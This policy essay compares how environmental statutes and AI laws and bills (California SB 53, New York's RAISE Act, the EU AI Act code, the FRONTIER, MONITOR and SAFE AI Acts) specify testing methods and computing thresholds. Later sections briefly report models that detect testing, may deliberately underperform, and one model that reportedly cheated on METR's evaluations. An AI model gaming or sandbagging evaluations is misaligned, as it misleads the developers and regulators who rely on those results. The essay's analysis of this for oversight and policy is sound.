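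The same court has a similar dispute over EPA's standards for mercury from power plants. In 2020 EPA gave little weight to the benefits of reducing particles, which mercury controls also capture. It gave those benefits more weight in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 declined to value any of the health benefits, according to the National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026). Two lawsuits over the 2026 repeal were pending in June.

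A June 2026 court decision shows how much more a statute can protect. EPA had asked an appeals court to throw out the agency's own 2024 limit on fine particles, arguing among other things that it should have considered cost. The court refused because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base the limit on health, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*. A new administration could not by itself change what EPA could consider in setting the limit, because Congress had settled that, but it could stop valuing the deaths that cleaner air prevents, which Congress had left open.

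### Two EPA rules that lasted only months

Regulations are normally harder to undo than guidance, but two that EPA adopted at the end of President Trump's first term lasted less than six months.

In December 2020 EPA issued a rule requiring itself to prepare a cost-benefit analysis for every significant Clean Air Act rule. Each analysis had to follow accepted best practice and show the benefits of reducing the targeted pollutant separately from other benefits. EPA rescinded the 2020 rule in May 2021, under President Biden. It treated the rule as internal procedure, so it did not have to take public comments first. Supporters of the 2020 rule wanted to stop EPA from justifying costly rules by their side benefits. But if the rule had survived, EPA would probably have found it harder to stop valuing health benefits in 2026.

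EPA developed the second rule, on scientific transparency, through 2020 and published it on January 6, 2021. It required the agency to give less weight to studies of how harm varies with dose if outsiders could not get the underlying data. EPA put the rule into effect at once, instead of waiting the usual 30 days. A federal judge in Montana ruled on January 27 that skipping the wait was unlawful, and threw the rule out on February 1 at the new administration's request, 26 days after it took effect.

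Both rules were unusually vulnerable because EPA finished them just before a change of president. A rule adopted early in a presidency would probably last longer, since an agency usually needs a year or more to replace one. But a regulation mainly delays a later administration that wants a different method.

### What has stayed the same

Mannix and Dooling (2019) found remarkable consistency across six presidents, from Reagan to Trump. Presidents of both parties required agencies to compare costs and benefits and kept a White House office to check the results. Blomquist also notes that the core of the analysis survived for more than 40 years. This is good evidence against the view that each new president rewrites everything.

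The duty to analyse remains and now extends to most independent agencies. The basic arithmetic of discounting and comparing alternatives has not changed.

Agencies have become much less consistent in what they count. Mannix and Dooling's finding of consistency was never true of every number, since the social cost of carbon had already fallen from about $51 to $7 when they wrote. During President Trump's first term, EPA also left some benefits out of its main estimates, including climate benefits abroad and the benefits of reducing particles under the mercury rule, but it still generally estimated the effects of air pollution on health. By the end of 2026 it had stopped valuing both climate and health benefits. The finding therefore still holds for the duty to analyse costs and benefits, but no longer for the method.

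In 2023 the Biden administration overruled many of its reviewers, but it published a draft, answered comments and replaced the old estimate with a new one. Critics could rerun the analysis with their preferred discount rate. The Trump administration, by contrast, has mostly removed estimates since 2025 without replacing them, so critics have no figure to test.

### Why guidance is not enough

Robinson thinks people who argue about the wording of Circular A-4 miss a larger problem, that agencies often ignore it. Many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some include no numerical estimate of benefits. Agencies also seldom show how a rule's effects differ between rich and poor people, although presidents have asked for this since 1993.

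Robinson does not claim to know why. Agencies may lack data, time or staff, or may disagree with the guidance. Analysts may not understand the methods, or may worry about undermining a policy the administration wants. The White House may also do too little to enforce its own guidance.

Robinson's main remedy is to train analysts and pay for research. The circular states that nobody can do a good regulatory analysis "according to a formula", and few university courses teach the subject in depth. An analyst who wants to know what people would pay to avoid an illness may have to run a new survey, but the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get White House clearance first, and that takes a long time. Robinson also proposes a central library of completed analyses so that agencies can build on earlier work.

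This argument counts against fixing methods in statute as much as against relying on guidance. If analysts lack the data to estimate how a rule's costs fall on different income groups, they will lack it whether the instruction comes from the White House or Congress. A legislature could help more by funding research or making surveys easier to approve. But training would not have prevented the changes of 2025 and 2026, because EPA already had the staff, software and studies to value cleaner air.

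### Bills that would restrict the evidence

When members of Congress have tried to control methods directly, they have often proposed forbidding particular kinds of evidence. The best-known examples are the "secret science" bills, which would have barred EPA from acting on research unless the data were public and others could reproduce the results. A Republican-controlled House passed versions in 2014, 2015 and 2017 with few Democratic votes, the last by 228 to 194. The Senate passed none of them, and no version has become law.

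The principle behind the bills is reasonable, since outside experts can find errors only if they can check the work. But some of the main studies linking particles to early deaths used medical records that researchers had promised to keep confidential. The bills would have made such studies hard to use, however sound they were. Such studies can be checked in other ways. In the late 1990s the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the car industry fund jointly, gave independent researchers the confidential data from two of the most disputed studies, and in 2000 those researchers broadly confirmed the original findings.

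EPA's January 2021 transparency rule was a milder version of the same idea, and President Trump returned to that idea in a May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science." Congress and the executive branch were therefore pursuing the same policy, with support mainly from one party in both.

The No IRIS Act is a more direct attempt to exclude evidence. IRIS is an EPA programme, begun in 1985, that assesses which health effects a chemical can cause and at what doses. EPA and many state regulators use its results. Republicans introduced the bill in both chambers in February 2025. It would prohibit EPA from using IRIS assessments in its rules, permits and enforcement. It had not become law by December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

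Supporters of the bill object that Congress never authorised IRIS and that its assessments are slow and too cautious. They have some evidence, since a National Academies committee sharply criticised a draft formaldehyde assessment in 2011. But in 2018 a later committee found that the programme had improved considerably. Legislators could address the criticism by setting a quality standard or requiring independent review. The bill would instead exclude every IRIS assessment regardless of quality, including any that chemical companies accept.

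Republicans have also tried to legislate on the social cost of carbon. In 2013 the House voted to stop EPA from using it in certain energy rules without a further act of Congress, but the Senate did not take up the bill. A 2021 Democratic bill would have required people who submit research to an agency to disclose the research's financial ties to the industry concerned.

These bills suggest that legislators are no less partisan about methods than presidents are. The laws that Congress has passed, however, are less partisan. Both parties supported the tenfold margin for children in 1996, and the House passed the 2016 chemicals law by 403 votes to 12. This is partly because a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, whereas a president can change a method without persuading anyone in the other party.

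Because of the same process, Congress often settles nothing. It has never set or banned a social cost of carbon for the whole government, so presidents have been free to change it.

State legislatures face fewer obstacles, and some have written the figure into law. In 2019 Washington State required electric utilities to use the working group's 2016 estimate at a 2.5% discount rate when planning new power supplies. That estimate is $76 for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. Washington's figure stayed the same when the presidency changed parties in 2021 and 2025, but also in 2023, when EPA's new research raised the estimate at that discount rate to $120.

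## What AI laws and bills say about testing for dangerous capabilities

No AI law in force specifies a particular test for dangerous capabilities. California and New York require developers to publish how they test, and the EU requires tests that reflect "the state of the art". Bills before the US Congress would let the Commerce Department, private verifiers or both choose the method. Most of these laws and bills do fix the amount of computing used in training above which the rules apply.

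### California's vetoed bill of 2024

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol that included tests of whether the model, or a version that someone else had modified, posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

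SB 1047 would have left the choice of tests to the developer, who would have had to take reasonable care in choosing them and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. An independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying. The bill combined this quality standard for the tests with a decision rule that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

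Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if he amended it. Its main concern about testing was that the state might require the wrong safety practices while companies were still finding out which ones worked. It wanted companies to devise their own plans and to face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. In August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it was not certain.

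Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said that rules for such a young technology had to be adaptable, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

The criticism about adaptability is weak when applied to the bill's testing rules, because developers could have changed their tests whenever they had good reason to. From 2027, a state agency could also have changed the computing threshold. But a duty of reasonable care can make practice rigid even if the statute names no method. Once a court had accepted one company's tests as reasonable, other companies would have had a strong incentive to copy them and less reason to try something better.

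### What the state laws require

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides which capabilities would be dangerous, tests its models for them, uses outside assessors, and takes account of national and international standards. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping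 its developer's control.

A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements about the risk or departs from its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and a developer that ran weak tests and described them accurately would comply. The law relies on outsiders to read the framework and object. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

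New York's legislature took a stricter approach at first. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace much of it with wording close to California's. The final version has no ban on release. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

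Illinois has enacted a related law, SB 315, which adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits can reveal that a company skipped tests it promised to run, but they do not necessarily show whether the tests themselves were any good.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a higher standard for the tests themselves. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce it from August 2026.

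When the EU adopted the Act, there were hardly any standardised protocols for such tests. The Act therefore lets developers rely on a code of practice until a formal European standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

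The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the developer must run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The code suggests methods such as question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. It does not specify which questions to ask or what score is too high. Its guidance on elicitation is more demanding, requiring testers to try to match the skill and resources of likely misusers and to guard against a model deliberately performing badly.

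Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none suitable. Developers define in advance the levels of risk they will accept. If a model exceeds those levels, the developer must reduce the risk before going further, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. The Commission can test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

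Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to change the quality standard. The Commission's AI Office can organise a revision of the code, and developers can improve their tests at any time. This arrangement resembles EU chemicals law, except that the European Parliament cannot block a change to the code. The AI governance researchers Schuett and co-authors recommended a similar approach in 2024, starting with broad principles and adding detailed rules later.

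The table compares the EU rules with California's. New York's law mostly follows the California model.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of specificity | Quality standard, with listed factors in the code | Duty to analyse, with a list of what to publish |
| What the developer must test | Systemic risks, four of which the code names | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
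| Who chooses the method | Developer, guided by the code | Developer |
| Who runs the tests | Developer and usually outside evaluators; the Commission may run its own | Developer, with outside help if it chooses |
| How the method can change | The AI Office organises a revision of the code, or the developer updates its tests | Developer reviews its framework every year |
| What follows from a bad result | Developer must reduce the risk before going further; the Commission can order a recall | Whatever the developer's framework provides |

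### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law that requires tests for dangerous capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

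Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July bill would have blocked new state rules on the same subjects, whereas the revision would override only weaker ones. The revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

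The revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how they would choose their methods. To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan to the Commerce Department that lists the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. Commerce grants the licence only if every part of the plan is adequate. It must revoke the licence if technology makes the organisation's methods obsolete. It must also do so if models the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

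Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier. The verifier would report to Commerce at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards, including those for models it uses internally, were adequate. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year.

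Supporters like this division of labour because the methods can change without a new law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same point. A Washington Examiner opinion piece on an earlier draft, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argued for private verifiers rather than government testers because "the tests don't exist yet".

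The bill sets a cost-benefit test but does not explain how to carry it out. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring benefits worth $30 billion and estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At 2%, the expected loss is $40 billion, and it fails. A verifier's estimate of a small probability could therefore decide the outcome, much as the choice of a low-dose model can decide a chemical assessment.

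Two verifiers might also reach different answers about the same model, and their results would be hard to compare, as EPA's and OSHA's cancer estimates were. Because a developer hires its own verifier, it could look for a lenient one. The bill is meant to limit this through conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. It also requires GAO to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Whether that would be enough depends on how readily Commerce revoked licences, and it might hesitate if only two or three verifiers were qualified.

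Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a poor assessment would not by itself stop a release. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Fathom supported the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent.

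### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear. If a developer needs approval, weak or inconclusive tests can delay a release, so the developer has a reason to pay for better ones. The tenfold safety factor for children gives pesticide makers a similar incentive. If the government has to prove an imminent catastrophe, inconclusive tests favour release, much as the "least burdensome" test favoured chemical makers.

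The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, would give the government the largest role. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

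The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, the centre would have to decide how to measure capability. A company might be within the limit on one set of tests and over it on another, so this technical choice would partly determine how fast companies could develop AI.

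Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timing. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, whereas most other measures would take 18 months.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of specificity | Quality standard, with a decision rule | Duty to test, with approval before release | Duty to test against standards the government sets |
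| What must be tested | Whether safeguards make catastrophic risk acceptable | Advanced models before release | Models before internal use or release |
| Who chooses the method | Licensed verifiers, within Commerce's minimum requirements | New regulator in Commerce, with verifiers | Commerce |
| Who runs the tests | Developers, with verifiers assessing the largest ones | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
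| How the method can change | Verifiers update their methods or lose their licences | Regulator revises the evaluation system | Commerce revises its standards |
| What follows from a bad result | Suspension if catastrophe is imminent | No approval | Commerce can block the model |

*The entries on the FRONTIER Act's methods and penalties follow the July text.*

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the senator's framework, which has no bill text, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set the standards. Government and third parties would test continuously.

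Some other bills would specify who does the testing or what is tested. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) up to 60 days to check models for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce centre to track a single capability, the ability of AI systems to carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

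Anthropic now supports more regulation at the federal level than it did in California in 2024. In October 2026 it was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws, such as California's.

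### Federal arrangements without a statute

President Trump has mostly relied on voluntary testing. His executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to develop a framework that lets companies give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

In practice the government has sometimes gone further. That same month, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use for nearly three weeks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this "de facto licensing" and objects that the president took control of releases without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. If it is right about the secrecy, outsiders cannot check which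 tests the government relied on or what result it considered too dangerous. A statute that left the method entirely to the Commerce Department could still require it to publish the tests it uses and the results it considers too dangerous.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI with Trump. Its main measures include safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff replied that competition and the profit motive make voluntary promises hard to keep.

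A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline may bring in auditors much sooner than a statute would, since Illinois will not require them until 2028. But hiring an auditor does not settle what the auditor should check or against what standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework for relying on evaluations and audits whose methods nobody has yet developed. The president can also drop the accord, the deadline or the executive order at any time, as he dropped the 2023 edition of Circular A-4.

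### Computing thresholds

Computing thresholds are the clearest example of a technical number in AI legislation, though they determine which models a law covers, not how to test them. Legislators use them because developers can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until it exists.

A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

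President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the figure of 10^26 prominent by using it to decide which developers had to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted the number. The laws and bills differ in who can change the number.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
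| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | A state agency, from 2027, for the number of operations |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, but only upwards |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Energy Department proposes and Congress approves |
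| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, plus a revenue test | Congress |

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that smaller models might also be dangerous, yet SB 53 made the threshold harder to change. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to pass a law to change them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a similar restriction. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

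A threshold can become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some whose models are far behind the best, which is a reason to raise it. But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, which is a reason to lower it. Suppose the computing needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. A model with that ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and later ones would fall below a threshold of 10^26.

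The July FRONTIER Act addresses only the first problem. It requires Commerce to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose a catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in efficiency, but allows it only to raise the threshold. If smaller models became dangerous, Commerce could not cover them without a new law. The EU Act is more flexible. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or reach. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it does not pose such a risk.

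Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, sets its threshold in dollars instead of computing operations. That avoids choosing a technical number, but which models the law covers would still depend on computing prices. If cloud prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much computing, and a model covered at the old prices may no longer qualify.

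## Whether AI testing methods are ready to be fixed in law

El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that regulators in the EU and the US treat evaluation as essential but leave its technical content to industry. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for this approach in *From Principles to Rules*. They advised governments to keep most requirements abstract at first, supervise developers closely, and write more specific rules as testing matured. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, and developments in 2025 and 2026 help to test most of them.

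### Rules, principles and who should specify them

A rule prescribes particular conduct, such as following a named test protocol. A principle sets an aim, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable, but a regulator has to judge each case. Most requirements fall between the two.

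The legislature, a regulator or a standards body also has to fill in the detail. To choose among them, Schuett and colleagues suggest asking which knows most about the subject, how often the requirement will need updating, whose interests match the law's aim, and whether the higher bodies can supervise the lower ones.

They concluded that none of these bodies should yet specify the method for dangerous-capability evaluations, mainly because the best way to elicit a model's abilities differs from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know most about it. A law could still name the kinds of capability to test, require independent testers, and require that release decisions take the results into account. They also thought governments could already specify what information developers must report.

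The seven assumptions are:

- Experts understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Frontier developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
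- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If any of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a more rule-based approach might be better.

### Tests that stopped being informative

The assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that practices are immature have held up well. Tests of AI models often saturate, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to show how they differ. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the biological-risk evaluations of eight AI companies. The companies most often reported results on public benchmarks, all of which had saturated rapidly, including some meant to measure practical laboratory skills.

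The same has happened to tests of hacking ability. Cybench, a set of security challenges, appeared in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 89% of single attempts on average, and two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded every time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to keep ahead by adding harder tasks. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, it reported that even the larger collection was nearly saturated.

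A test with too few hard tasks cannot show where a model's ability ends. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If a law had set a limit of 24 hours, regulators could not have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it. Having too few hard tasks also makes the results depend more on the analyst's choices. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

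*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 general benchmarks for language models had saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a difference that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes is not statistically significant. If new benchmarks saturate almost as often as old ones, a review every five years, like the one Congress requires for air-quality standards, would be too slow.

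*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that tests of biological information have saturated, but that scores are still rising on tests of design and of the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. It remains uncertain how much models would help someone make a weapon from start to finish.

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its biology testing. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

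Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. This statement alone would be weak evidence, because a developer has an interest in keeping its commitments flexible, but METR and Epoch AI found the same problem with the tests.

### How much the result depends on the tester

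The number of attempts a tester allows can reverse a result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. The chance of at least one success rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) with 20 attempts and to more than 99% with 100.

Published results on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises from 2023, show a similar range. Google DeepMind researchers reported a score of 29% in early 2024, and another group later reached 72%. In December 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported 95% after improving the prompts and tools and allowing several attempts. Some of the increase came from newer models rather than from elicitation. But a law with a 50% pass mark could have produced opposite verdicts within a year, depending on who ran the test.

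Even small changes in software can affect test results. Anthropic recently updated the way it runs a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Before the update, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After it, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if a statute had set the pass mark at 0.57, the update would have changed whether each model passed.

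Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores badly even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore used an earlier version without the safeguards for several biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A developer that tested only the finished product could truthfully report lower scores, although someone who got around the safeguards might get much more help than those scores suggest.

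Some models also appear to detect when they are being tested. A system card Anthropic published in February 2026 has sections on this and on models that may deliberately perform badly. If a model behaves differently during testing, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A fixed, public test is probably easier to detect than a varied one. Volkswagen's software, for example, detected the fixed EU driving cycle.

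### Who designs the tests

The evidence is weaker for the assumption that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. Outside organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics designed or helped design many of the biology tests in Anthropic's September report. METR, also an outside organisation, developed the time horizon measure. Developers still have an advantage in elicitation, because they know their models and control access to them.

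Schuett and colleagues say that more detailed rules might be appropriate if people outside the companies could innovate about as well as those inside. But outside testers have few resources. METR, for example, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases.

Outside testers also struggle when a model breaks the rules of a test. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that it did not consider any of its figures "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. The newsletter also quotes a journalist who explained that the model cheated too much for the testers to measure it. A better-funded tester would have had the same problem.

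### Commitments that developers changed

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

The changes affected testing as well as safeguards:

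- OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had further training for a particular use. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, criticised this, though he welcomed the update as a whole, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also moved the risk of persuasion outside the framework.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly by a number, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.
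- Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the categories the policy covers.
- xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026 without publishing any account of the changes. In one revision it added discretionary language in several places, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

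Weaker wording does not prove that a company's practice got worse. A company may find that an early commitment was badly designed, or improve its tests while simplifying its public documents. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think Anthropic was right to admit that it might not keep its promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on overall risk. But Williams and Freund also worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

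Anthropic reasoned that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. A statute that punishes bad test results more heavily likewise gives developers more reason to find a favourable way of running the tests.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. This supports the assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, because a company may judge a precaution worthwhile for society and still decline to take it. A law that bound every developer would reduce this competitive pressure.

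California already requires a developer that makes a material change to publish a justification within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog. Zhu doubts that either is enough. Eight of the revisions came with a published explanation, and Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of each material change, and its direction, from that explanation alone. The reader could not do so for 64% of the changes, and for 30% the explanation did not even mention the general subject. Developers left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

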